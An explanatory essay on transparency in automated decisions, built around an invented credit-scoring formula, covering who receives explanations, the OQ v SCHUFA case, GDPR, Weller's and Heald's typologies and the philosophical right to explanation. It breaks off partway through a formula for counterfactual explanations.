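# What transparency means in automated decision-making: who receives explanations, who benefits, and the conflict with privacy

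## Automated decisions and the parties who want to see into them

An automated decision is a decision about a person made wholly or largely by software. For example, a bank's computer may turn down a credit application, or a recruiting program may reject a candidate before anyone at the firm has read the CV. Landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police forces and social media platforms all use such systems, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. The people affected usually see little beyond the outcome. Lawmakers, campaigners and companies most often propose transparency as the remedy, but they mean quite different things by it, largely because they have different people in mind.

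Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines for AI and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Privacy appeared in 47. The count is now dated, but what they found about the meaning of transparency still holds up. They reached 73 by grouping explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and several other terms under one heading, and the guidelines disagreed about what should be disclosed: the source code, the uses of the data, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists transparency and privacy, along with fairness and accountability, as the four principles that made it into legislation.

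### From data to a refusal

Most automated decisions about people follow the same steps. Somebody collects data about the person. A model, which is a rule that developers usually fit to records of earlier cases, converts the data into a score. A threshold then converts the score into an outcome.

Take an invented lender with a very small model:

score = 0.5 + 0.01 × income − 0.1 × missed payments

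Income is in thousands of euros per year, missed payments is the number on the applicant's credit record, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.6 or more. The score is a number of points, not a probability of repayment, since a rich enough applicant would score above 1. An applicant who earns 28,000 euros and has missed three payments scores 0.5 + 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.48, so the lender refuses. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 0.5 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.8.

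Even in a system this small, a bad refusal could have several causes. The data may be wrong. If two of the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name, the applicant's correct score is 0.68 and she should have had the loan. The weights may be wrong, because a missed payment may predict default much less well than the 0.1 implies. The threshold is a business choice that data cannot settle, and at 0.45 the applicant would get the loan with her original score.

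Real scoring works the same way, but with more inputs and often more companies. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a consumer will repay. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), describes the assumption behind these scores, which is that the past behaviour of people with comparable characteristics predicts how a person will behave. The case began when a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the individual elements and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

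The German court hearing the case saw that the applicant could be left without an explanation. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it had never had the details of how the score was calculated. The EU court prevented this by ruling that the score itself counts as an automated decision where a client such as a bank gives it a determining role in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

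### Who wants to know what

Part of OQ's difficulty was finding the right party to ask. In the invented example, suppose a software company fitted the formula to the lender's past loans and the lender now runs it. At least seven parties then have some interest in knowing how the refusal was reached.

| Party | At the lender | What they would ask about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software company | Does the formula predict repayment, and where does it go wrong? |
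| Deployer | The lender and its staff | Can we rely on the 0.48, and can we defend the refusal if she complains? |
| Affected person | The applicant | Why did you refuse me, are your facts right, and what would change the answer? |
| Auditor or regulator | A financial supervisor, a data protection authority, an ombudsman | Did the lender follow the law here, and does it wrongly refuse some groups more often than others? |
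| The public | Everyone else who lives with such systems | Should lenders decide this way at all? |
| Competitors | Other lenders | What are the weights and the threshold, and can we copy them? |
| People whose records trained the model | Earlier borrowers | Did you use my record, what does it do to other people, and can anyone find me in it? |

The terms developer and deployer come from *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), which also distinguishes the party that receives an explanation from the party that benefits from it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides the roles differently and uses a loan application as one of its cases. Most usefully, it splits the deployer in two. A customer-facing employee types in the 28 and the 3 and passes on the answer, while more senior staff have already decided what follows from a given score. The employee may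 therefore know no more about the formula than the applicant does. Roles can also merge, as when a lender writes its own software and is both developer and deployer.

Competitors are not among Tomsett and colleagues' roles, but they belong in the table because they are a large part of why companies withhold information. Weller worries that if all code and data are open, nobody will have much reason to invest in building a better system. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may also fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. In the invented formula, an applicant with three missed payments scores exactly 0.6 if she declares an income of 40,000 euros, so if she has seen the formula, she knows what figure to write on the form. How much this matters depends on the input. The lender can ask for payslips to check her income, and she cannot edit the credit record that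 lists her missed payments. She can still raise her score by paying her bills on time, but that is not cheating.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that people like the earlier borrowers may not know that a developer used their data. They may object or ask for deletion, but deletion can have less effect than they expect. Some models compare each new case directly with stored ones, so removing a record changes the results at once. In others, such as neural networks, the record has already shaped the weights, and the results don't change until someone retrains the model. The invented lender's formula is also of this second kind, so erasing a borrower's file leaves the 0.01 and the 0.1 unchanged.

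In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about transparency in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Among people who build such systems, 53% thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. The study applies to lending only by analogy, because chatbot users choose the tool and refused loan applicants do not. The policymakers' figure also rests on just 56 people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and onward referrals. The gap between builders and users is better supported, with 94 builders and 250 users surveyed. All three groups had much the same idea of what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy, so different goals alone do not explain the gap. Users were more likely to find that the features they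 cared about were missing.

### One decision or the whole system

The questions in the table also differ in scope, whichever party asks them. Some concern this refusal, and others concern the lender's whole system. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the whole system behaves. For the refused applicant, a local explanation might be that her income added 0.28 to her score, her missed payments took off 0.30, and the total fell 0.12 short of the threshold. A global explanation would be that, for every applicant, each extra thousand euros of yearly income adds 0.01 and each missed payment removes 0.1, so one missed payment cancels out ten thousand euros of income.

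With a formula this simple, anyone who has the global explanation and the applicant's two figures can work out the local explanation. That stops being true as models grow. A lender might be able to say fairly exactly which facts led it to reject one application, yet have no short description of how its system treats applicants in general. Conversely, "we mainly consider income and payment history" may be a true account of the system without helping the applicant discover that the agency has mixed up her file with someone else's.

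The kind of explanation a party needs depends on its question. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation. A regulator investigating her complaint needs one too, but the same regulator checking for discrimination has to look at the whole system, because a single score of 0.48 could equally come from a fair lender or an unfair one. The earlier borrowers have no current decision to ask about, so Tomsett and colleagues conclude that explanations of particular outputs don't help them and that only information about the system's workings and its training data can.

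### Three reasons why people cannot see in

People often call an automated system a "black box", a phrase that conflates three obstacles that call for different remedies. Larsson and Heintz (2020) distinguish them in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, drawing on earlier work by Jenna Burrell and others.

One obstacle is secrecy, where the lender knows the formula but won't disclose it. It may want to protect a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, or to stop applicants from gaming the system. A statute or court order can remove this obstacle quickly.

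Another obstacle is the reader's lack of expertise. Suppose the lender prints the formula on its refusal letters. Some applicants will be able to calculate their scores, but others won't understand the algebra. Publication doesn't help them unless someone explains the formula in plain language or reads it on their behalf. Specialists can make mistakes too. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misused popular tools for explaining models and put too much trust in the charts.

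The last obstacle is the complexity of the model. Suppose the software company replaces the formula with five hundred decision trees and averages their answers. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and together they draw on two hundred facts about the applicant. Even if the company withholds nothing, its expert engineers can print every branch and still be unable to say in a sentence why this applicant scored 0.48. Developers can be wrong about their own systems for this reason. Weller gives the example of an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies on its test pictures but may be relying on the snow in the background. The developers could not detect this from its accuracy figures.

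The right remedy for a lack of transparency depends on its cause, and complexity gets too much of the attention. Complexity was not the obstacle in the dispute between OQ and SCHUFA, because SCHUFA could have listed the elements in its model and their weights but declined to.

### What makes data personal

Some secrecy exists to protect privacy rather than trade, because the material that would explain a decision is often information about people, which the law protects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the subject, defines personal data in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The applicant's income and missed payments are personal data, and so is the 0.48, since it relates to her. Data can be personal even without a name, because the definition covers people who can be identified indirectly.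 A file that gives a borrower's date of birth, village and employer, for example, will usually point to one person. EU institutions are negotiating changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, October 2026) reports that the member states' position keeps the existing definition.

In the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the lender, and a "data subject" is anyone the data are about. Tomsett and colleagues use "data-subject" more narrowly, for the people whose data trained the model, which may confuse people who read both.

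The regulation both requires openness and restricts it. Article 5 requires controllers to process data transparently towards the person concerned, but also to limit the data to what their purpose requires and to keep it secure. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Both demands address the power that an organisation gains over people by holding facts about them, so they conflict less than they appear to. The applicant needs to see her file in order to correct it and to dispute what the lender did with it. Her neighbours, her employer and other lenders have no such claim. Weller observes that the same person may want her own data kept private and also want to know how the system that uses it works, including both its algorithms and its data.

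The lender can largely satisfy both demands as long as it shows the applicant only her own two figures and the formula. But if it subtracted 0.30 for three missed payments because earlier borrowers with similar records failed to repay, the applicant may reasonably ask who those borrowers were and how similar they were to her. A full answer would disclose their incomes and debts.

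## Who receives an explanation and who gains from it

Whether the lender owes the applicant that full answer depends on what she wants it for and whether somebody else could make better use of it. The same goes for transparency in general, which has five parts: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, for what purpose, and for whose benefit. "The lender is transparent" specifies only who discloses.

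Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Your three missed payments took 0.30 off your score", so that she can check her record. The letter succeeds if she notices that two of the payments belong to somebody else. It doesn't tell her enough to qualify next time, because she also needs to know that at her present income she can have at most one missed payment. It is nearly useless to a supervisor looking for discrimination, who needs to see thousands of decisions. The whole formula would let the applicant work out more, provided she can do the algebra. The credit agency could list the creditors and dates, which would help her recognise debts that aren't hers, whereas the lender may hold only the number of missed payments. If the letter is meant to benefit a lender that wants fewer complaints, it succeeds when she gives up, even though she had a good case.

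In *Transparency you can trust*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) also treat transparency as a relation. They see it as communication between a provider and a user, and its value depends on whether the provider deserves trust. On this view, the applicant should read the same letter more sceptically if the lender has a history of misleading customers.

The discloser also matters because it can control the content. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish disclosure, where outsiders get the documents themselves, from communication, where the organisation writes its own account and decides what to leave out. They object that debates about AI have largely replaced disclosure with communication, so outsiders cannot compare the account with the original. They accept that raw documents are harder to read, but such documents are also harder to doctor,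 and lawyers, academics and campaigners can read them on other people's behalf.

### Weller's eight types

Weller lists eight types of transparency, with the audience, purpose and beneficiary of each. A "user" in this list can be someone who operates the system or, as in credit approval, someone the system makes decisions about.

| Type | Audience | Purpose | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developer | See what works, what fails and why | Developer, and the people the system then treats better |
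| General grasp | User | Predict what the system will do in new situations, and build trust in it | User |
| Society's comfort | The public | Become comfortable with the system's strengths and limitations | The public |
| Challenge | User | Check one decision and contest it | The same user |
| Expert audit | Expert, perhaps a regulator | Trace a decision in detail and assign responsibility | People harmed by the decision, and the public |
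| Safety testing | Testers | Check the system against safety standards | Anyone the system could harm |
| Reassurance | User | Feel comfortable enough to keep using the system | Deployer |
| Steering | User | Take some action, such as buying a product | Deployer |

Weller names the deployer as the beneficiary of reassurance and steering, and says only that the other types broadly benefit society. The narrower beneficiaries in the table are inferred from each type's purpose, as is the audience for safety testing. Audience and beneficiary are easy to confuse. When Felzmann and colleagues rearranged the list by stakeholder, they put reassurance under the deployer, its beneficiary, although they arranged their other rows by audience. Their version has no row for safety testing or steering.

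Weller suggests judging an explanation by whether its audience gets better at something. If a beginner at chess plays better after hearing "try to control the center", the advice was good, and nobody has to measure what the beginner was thinking. Weller does not assign a test to each type of transparency, but most of the types suggest one.

To test whether an explanation helps with debugging, the software company could plant a fault, such as counting missed payments twice for applicants who have moved house, and see whether engineers with the explanation find it sooner than those without it. Asking users to predict the system's decisions tests their general understanding of it. An employee who understands the invented formula should expect the lender to refuse someone with an income of 45,000 euros and four missed payments, because the score is 0.55. Weller also offers a harder test, based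 on a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, of whether the person could recreate the whole system with expert help.

Society's comfort is harder to test. Asking people whether they feel comfortable isn't enough, because a good advertising campaign could produce the same answers. A better test would be whether the public trusts accurate lenders more than inaccurate ones. Another of Weller's suggestions is to have someone explain the system to a newcomer and then test the newcomer. This suits the public well because many people will hear about credit scoring from a journalist or a relative, so an explanation must still be understood after it is retold.

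A researcher could test explanations meant to help people challenge a decision by giving them to applicants whose files contain known errors and counting how many find the errors. The researcher should also count how many applicants with correct files make hopeless appeals, because an explanation that leads everyone to appeal doesn't help applicants judge their own cases.

An expert audit needs much more material. The deployer may have to store key data so that the expert can trace each logical step, for instance after a self-driving car crashes. At the lender, the expert passes the test if she can reproduce the 0.48 from the stored records and say whether the agency, the software company or the lender made the mistake. Tomsett and colleagues add that if the lender generates an explanation afterwards, it should be identical to the one it gave at the time. An examiner who tests "what if" cases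 also needs the system to respond as it would have at the time, which could take a lot of resources if the system keeps learning.

Safety testers try to predict failures, so the natural measure of their work is how many later failures they foresaw. For example, they might ask what the formula would do in a recession, when thousands of normally reliable people miss a payment in the same month.

A sales department could test whether an explanation reassures customers by measuring whether they stay, and whether it steers them by measuring whether they buy. Neither result depends on what the customers have learned. A more revealing test of reassurance would be to give some customers an explanation with no content, since an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one in a photocopier experiment that Weller describes. For steering, a more revealing test would be to ask whether customers would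 have made the same choice if they had known everything the deployer knew.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Weller calls an explanation faithful if it accurately conveys a true understanding without hiding important details. Weller considers every type except reassurance and steering broadly beneficial, provided that the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters because these types work by giving people accurate beliefs. A false explanation can lead the engineer to repair a working part, the applicant to dispute the wrong entry, or the auditor to clear a lender that broke the law.

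A deployer that wants to reassure or steer people can succeed whether or not they end up with accurate beliefs. Requiring explanations to be true helps only a little because, as Weller points out, the deployer may have carefully chosen one faithful explanation out of many. For example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 euros, and then offer her a smaller loan at a higher rate. If it told her, just as truthfully, that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of three, she would probably check her record.

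Whether the version about income is faithful depends on whether the missed payments it hides are an important detail. They are essential if she wants to know whether the lender has its facts right, and much less important if she only wants to know how much she would have to earn. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on the explanation's purpose, and a lender that chooses the purpose can leave out a great deal without saying anything false.

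Weller regards testing explanations for faithfulness as an open problem, best tackled one context at a time. One difficulty is that an explanation can look right and still be wrong. In Weller's example, a classifier labels a photograph "beagle", and a second program estimates which part of the picture led to the label. Whether that part should include the dog's legs depends on what the classifier used, which nobody can tell by looking at the dog. Another difficulty is that fuller explanations are harder to follow, so the lender may have to either leave something out or confuse its reader.

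Even a faithful explanation can do harm, as a traffic example in Weller's paper shows. Six drivers cross a network by two equally slow routes, three on each, and every trip takes 83 units of time. The drivers then learn of a road that links the two routes. The first driver to use it saves time, so others follow, until the shared stretches are so crowded that every trip takes 92. Every driver ends up worse off, although the information was true and everyone had it. This can happen only where people's actions interfere with one another, so it is no reason to hide errors in the applicant's own file from her. It is more relevant to publishing the formula, because many applicants could act on it at once.

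### Who can see whom

Heald (2022) sorts transparency by direction in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*. Upwards transparency lets those at the top of a hierarchy watch those below, as when a state monitors its citizens. Downwards transparency lets the governed watch those who govern them. Inwards transparency lets outsiders see into an organisation, for example through freedom of information laws. Outwards transparency lets insiders see the world around the organisation.

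The labels "upwards" and "downwards" are easy to reverse. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) set out Heald's definitions but then use "upwards" for a tool that is downwards by those definitions. The tool let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, see how the people offering the jobs behaved. Heald says the choice of label doesn't affect the substance, which is true as long as each writer uses the labels consistently.

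Weller's eight types of transparency all concern what people learn about a system, while Heald's directions also cover what the system's owner learns about people. Before the applicant learns anything about the lender's system, the lender has already seen her income and her missed payments. If the lender counts as the more powerful party, that is upwards transparency, and the explanation she gets in return is a little downwards transparency. But the directions do not identify who benefits, since a letter that helps the applicant and a letter that merely calms her both count as downwards transparency.

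Heald also divides transparency by content. Event transparency covers results, while process transparency covers how an organisation reaches them, including its general procedures and its individual operations. A university can publish its marking rules and overall results without publishing the mark each examiner gave each student, and the lender could publish its scoring rules and approval rates while keeping individual files confidential. Heald expects individual operations to cause most of the difficulty, where openness conflicts with confidentiality and people behave differently because they know others are watching. Heald notes that people demand less openness of private firms than of governments, partly because firms don't usually spend public money.

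An organisation can disclose everything that the rules require and still inform nobody. Heald calls this nominal transparency, and calls transparency effective only when the audience can get, understand and use the information. The gap between nominal and effective transparency can widen while official scores improve, because organisations learn to report in the approved way. Heald's example is the United Kingdom, which ranks highly for openness about public finances although its Treasury has been keen to keep public-private partnerships off the government's balance sheet. Murray-Rust and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling transparency meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and gives them some possibility of acting.

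If the applicant can't understand her letter, the lender could write a clearer one, or someone could teach her more about scoring. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, warn against relying on education because, at worst, it makes individual users responsible for scrutinising the systems. That concern is reasonable because the lender writes the letter once for thousands of people, each of whom would otherwise have to learn how scoring works.

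### How lawyers and machine-learning researchers use the word

Some disagreements about transparency arise because professions use the word differently. Yeung and Weller (2018) compare lawyers with machine-learning researchers in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, though they admit that they have to generalise sweepingly. Machine-learning researchers increasingly use "transparency" to mean the ability to inspect a system's inner details, such as its entire code. They use "interpretability" when a person can understand why the system produced a particular output. Lawyers start from a concern about the abuse of power. People need to know the law to obey it, and they need to know how an official reached a decision to judge whether it was lawful. Published code might fully meet the researchers' definition of transparency and still be of little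 use to a lawyer.

Software designers also use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that designers may call a tool transparent when people stop noticing it and attend only to their task. A loan app that refuses people in four seconds without showing how it decided could be transparent in this sense.

Yeung and Weller also separate information, explanation and justification. "Your score was 0.48" is information. "We refused you because your missed payments brought your score below 0.6" is an explanation, because it gives a reason. To justify the refusal, the lender would also have to show that the decision met the legal criteria, for example that it took no forbidden factor into account. "We refused you because of your religion" might be a faithful explanation, but it would not justify the refusal, which the applicant could challenge in court.

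This distinction matters for technical explanations, which usually report what affected the output. The deduction of 0.30 contributed to the refusal, but it counts in favour of refusing her only if missed payments predict default, which the formula alone cannot show. If a court asks for a justification and the software company supplies a list of weights, both may believe the company has answered.

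The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Yeung and Weller follow here, holds that a good explanation is one that its intended audience could understand if they wanted to, given who they are and how much effort can reasonably be expected of them. A bad explanation is still an explanation, as when a lecturer gives primary school children a university-level account of laser radiation. By the same reasoning, a lender that sends an applicant five hundred decision trees has given the applicant an explanation, though a bad one.

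### Overlapping and unintended audiences

The five places are easy to fill in when each person belongs to one audience, but people often belong to several. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the decision-maker is when a system advises doctors on treatment, because the doctor uses the advice to decide but the patient has the final say. Patients need a comparison of the treatments if they are choosing and grounds for objecting if the doctor has already chosen, and a hospital can provide both.

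Deciding what to disclose is harder when one person's roles give her conflicting claims. Suppose the refused applicant works for a rival lender. She has a claim to know how the lender reached her score as an applicant, but not as a competitor. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, similarly want different disclosures for different audiences, though they note that the audiences overlap. But the applicant can't forget what she has learned when she goes to work. If the lender tells her that her income added 0.28 and her missed payments took off 0.30, she can divide by her own 28 and 3 to get both weights, then calculate the starting 0.5. With a formula this simple, one accurate letter is enough to reveal the whole model. A complicated model would be harder to recover from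 one letter, but a rival could collect many.

Information can also reach people it was not meant for. Heald gives the example of an investment fund that tells its investors what it holds. If it does so in real time and some of its assets are hard to sell, outsiders can bet against the shares it holds and worsen its difficulties when many investors want their money back. The disclosure then harms the investors it was meant to serve. Publishing the holdings later would give outsiders less to exploit.

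Telling people who has looked at their data is a weaker protection. Heald reports that in Norway anyone can look up anyone else's tax return, and the taxpayer learns who did. In some other countries, the same information would be useful to blackmailers or kidnappers. The person who looks up a return may also republish the figures, and the taxpayer won't be told who reads them after that.

Sometimes the people who should receive an explanation get none. Felzmann and colleagues criticize Weller's list for not distinguishing between kinds of user, such as disabled or secondary users. They also mention bystanders, who may unintentionally become involved in the operation of a smart speaker such as the Amazon Echo. A guest whose voice the speaker picks up has probably never seen the notice that the owner accepted.

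### Whether transparency matters for its own sake

Every test so far is based on the assumption that transparency serves a purpose, and Weller warns against forgetting this. If self-driving cars passed demanding safety tests and accidents were extremely rare, it might make sense to allow them on the road before anyone fully understood how they worked, since more people could die during the delay. Heald, too, values transparency as a means to other ends, and accepts that people will have to trade it off against privacy, confidentiality and security. Jobin and colleagues also found mainly practical aims when they looked at why ethics guidelines call for transparency. The primary aim was to minimise harm and improve AI, while some guidelines stressed legal benefits or trust.

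According to *What Is Transparency?* (2015), political discourse treats transparency both as a means to things like trust and accountability and as an end in itself. Busuioc and colleagues are also not fully consistent, since they call its value instrumental but describe it as an end value when defending public access to documents.

In *Seeing Transparency More Clearly*, Pozen rejects both positions in their simple form. Pozen argues that transparency is not a coherent ideal in itself and has no straightforward connection with the main goals of governance, so researchers need to study particular policies in their settings. The experiments that Felzmann and colleagues review fit the claim about goals. Explaining music recommendations made people more satisfied and more confident. Explaining recommendations about cultural heritage did not increase trust in the system, but people accepted more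 of the recommendations. That result would suit a deployer who wanted to steer people better than someone who hoped to build trust.

The hardest case for the purely instrumental view is a correct refusal that the applicant can't do anything about. Suppose an independent expert has checked her file, the formula and the law and found nothing wrong, and no realistic change would get her the loan. On the instrumental view, the expert's assurance ought to be enough, because an explanation would not correct an error or help her plan. But she might still want one. Yeung and Weller argue that people, as moral agents, want to understand why others have treated them in a certain way so that they can judge the treatment for themselves. Felzmann and colleagues report that the philosopher Onora O'Neill finds value in the act of informing someone as well as in the information, because the act can reassure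 the person that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

An instrumentalist can reply that transparency is still a means here, with respect for the applicant as the goal. But an instrumentalist who says this concedes most of the case for valuing transparency for its own sake, because the lender cannot respect the applicant's judgement while withholding the information she needs to judge. Yet valuing transparency for its own sake helps the lender little in deciding what to put in the letter, or when another borrower's privacy should come first. To decide these things, the lender has to know what the applicant is trying to do.

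## Explanations for the person the decision is about

Someone refused a loan may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different answer next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) treats these as three separate aims, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another. If the lender refused her over three missed payments and she did miss them, she has nothing to contest but may want to plan for her next application. If someone else with the same name missed two of them, she may want to contest the decision, and advice on changing her behaviour would not help. Philosophers disagree about whether the lender owes her help with any of these aims.

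### The argument from self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. Self-advocacy has three parts. Representation means having a say in the rules, accountability means getting mistakes and unfairness corrected, and agency means adapting one's behaviour to the rules. Accountability and agency roughly match the aims of contesting a decision and changing the next one. Representation goes beyond both, because an applicant might accept that the lender applied its formula correctly and still object to a formula that lets one missed payment cancel out ten thousand euros of income.

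The argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they live under hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of explaining is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement.

If all four hold, decision-makers owe people explanations as a matter of right, whether or not a statute says so.

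The claim about unavoidable institutions applies less clearly to private lenders, because a loan applicant, unlike a defendant in court, can go elsewhere. Vredenburgh counts a private institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that matter to justice, because going without them is too great a hardship to be a real choice. Vredenburgh also accepts that a society has less need for personalised explanations if its banks have to use a variety of scoring models. By the same reasoning, the need is greater if most banks buy their scores from one agency.

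The easiest premise to support is that opacity poses a threat. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of it couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Vredenburgh doesn't think this problem is unique to algorithms. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. faces an ordinary bureaucracy and never learns the charge against him.

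The claim that explanations work better than the alternatives is easier to dispute. A reliable institution could hire auditors and correct whatever they found, without explaining anything to individuals. Evidence of wrongdoing may also be enough for someone to challenge a decision without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test. The employers never explained their decisions, but his father, a retired lawyer, used that one result to file a discrimination complaint.

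Vredenburgh replies that most rejected candidates don't have a father who is a lawyer. A candidate who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score can't tell what the employer thought the score measured, or whether the score is a good measure of it. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer used the score.

This reply works better against bare evidence than against audits. Vredenburgh grants that American discrimination law starts from statistical patterns and only then requires the employer to justify itself. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. Audits are much worse at finding scattered errors. Suppose 1% of the lender's 50,000 files contain somebody else's debts. An auditor who draws a sample can estimate the error rate but will miss most of the 500 people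 affected, many of whom would recognise the mistake at a glance.

One objection to the premise about cost is that a simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while a detailed one may be too hard for her to understand. The lender could tailor each explanation to its reader, but that would take a great deal of staff time and require collecting more information about her. Vredenburgh responds by requiring less than critics fear. Decision-makers would owe people the main rules, the reasons for those rules, and general information about what leads people to satisfy them, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Experts, like the caseworkers who help people through welfare systems, would explain this information to them free of charge.

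Vredenburgh supports this with an Australian example. The government used an algorithm to find people whose income in some fortnight had been too high for the benefits they received. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, so the government sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an individual explanation. But the error in that case was in the rule, and claimants already knew what they had earned and when. The loan applicant needs to find an error in her file, so knowing that each missed payment takes off 0.1 won't help her unless the lender also tells her that it counted three.

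Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object to the argument at the same point, but their concern is that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. An explanation supports self-advocacy only if it is true and someone independent can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accurate decisions in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For example, a recruiter may spot a promising candidate by qualities that nobody had listed in advance, and a duty to give checkable reasons would push the recruiter back to the list. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to detailed explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may support one in particular cases.

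The objection is much stronger for hiring than for the hypothetical lender, which decided in advance to look for people who repay. The lender loses no accuracy by explaining a two-input formula, but it could lose some if a duty to explain forced it to give up its five hundred decision trees.

Karlan and Kugelberg also reject a general right to explanation, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to the research group MINT's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025). They accept that explanations sometimes matter. Their position is therefore closer to Vredenburgh's than their title, *No right to an explanation*, suggests, since the duties Vredenburgh proposes also shrink as the stakes fall.

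### Autonomy and the double standard

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that something would be missing from opaque decisions even if institutions never made mistakes and most of the case for accountability disappeared. In Vaassen's thought experiment, a system called GOV-1 handles all applications for government jobs and picks better candidates than any human team or rival program. The government takes responsibility for errors, the public trusts the system, and rejected candidates can have somebody else reconsider their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades, go abroad for a term or stay in the student union.

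Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to understand what causes its outcomes. A person who faces an opaque system therefore doesn't know how to influence it. If the decision is important enough, she can't plan her life around it and so loses some of her autonomy. She is also less responsible for the result, because people can hardly be held responsible for missing a goal when nobody would tell them how to reach it.

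This argument directly answers the objection from reliable institutions, but it doesn't quite support sending a letter of explanation after a refusal, because the student needs to know the criteria years before applying. GOV-1's owner could meet most of that need by publishing the criteria. A lender that printed its formula on the application form would also do a good deal to support its applicants' autonomy before refusing anyone.

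Vaassen admits that publishing criteria has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing this mainly helps people who can afford the fees. If it favours members of debating clubs, students will join to improve their applications, and membership will become a worse sign of debating skill. Experts who must give reasons everyone can follow may also stop using reasons only experts can appreciate. Vaassen therefore treats autonomy as one consideration among several.

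Zerilli and colleagues raise a different objection in a 2019 paper, which Vaassen answers. They argue that people accept decisions from judges and committee members without knowing how their brains work, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. A hiring committee might tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing, and nobody asks what happened in the members' brains. Vaassen also cites another critic, London, who points out that doctors prescribe common treatments that no one fully understands.

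The objection succeeds against a demand for every weight and branch of an algorithm, but it does little to weaken the arguments from autonomy and self-advocacy, which don't require that much detail. Vaassen asks only for the reliable links between inputs and outputs, such as the fact that better references would have got the candidate the job, and asks the same of a committee. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because technical tools make algorithms easier to explain.

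The human standard may also not be worth copying. Vaassen notes that a committee with implicit racial bias may consistently mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names, even though the bias is not part of its members' conscious beliefs. The reasons they give may then be sincere but leave out what made the difference. A lender can change one input to a program, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the decision changes, but it can't ask a loan officer to forget an application and judge it afresh under a different name.

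### The nearest input with a different outcome

The best-known method of explaining a decision to the person affected, the counterfactual explanation, relies on this kind of rerun. It states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. In the form Wachter and colleagues give it, the explanation states that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another specific score if those variables had had other specific values and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant learns how the result depended on facts about her without having to learn how the model works internally.

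Many changes would reverse a refusal, so the method looks for the smallest. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

arg min over x′ of max over λ of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

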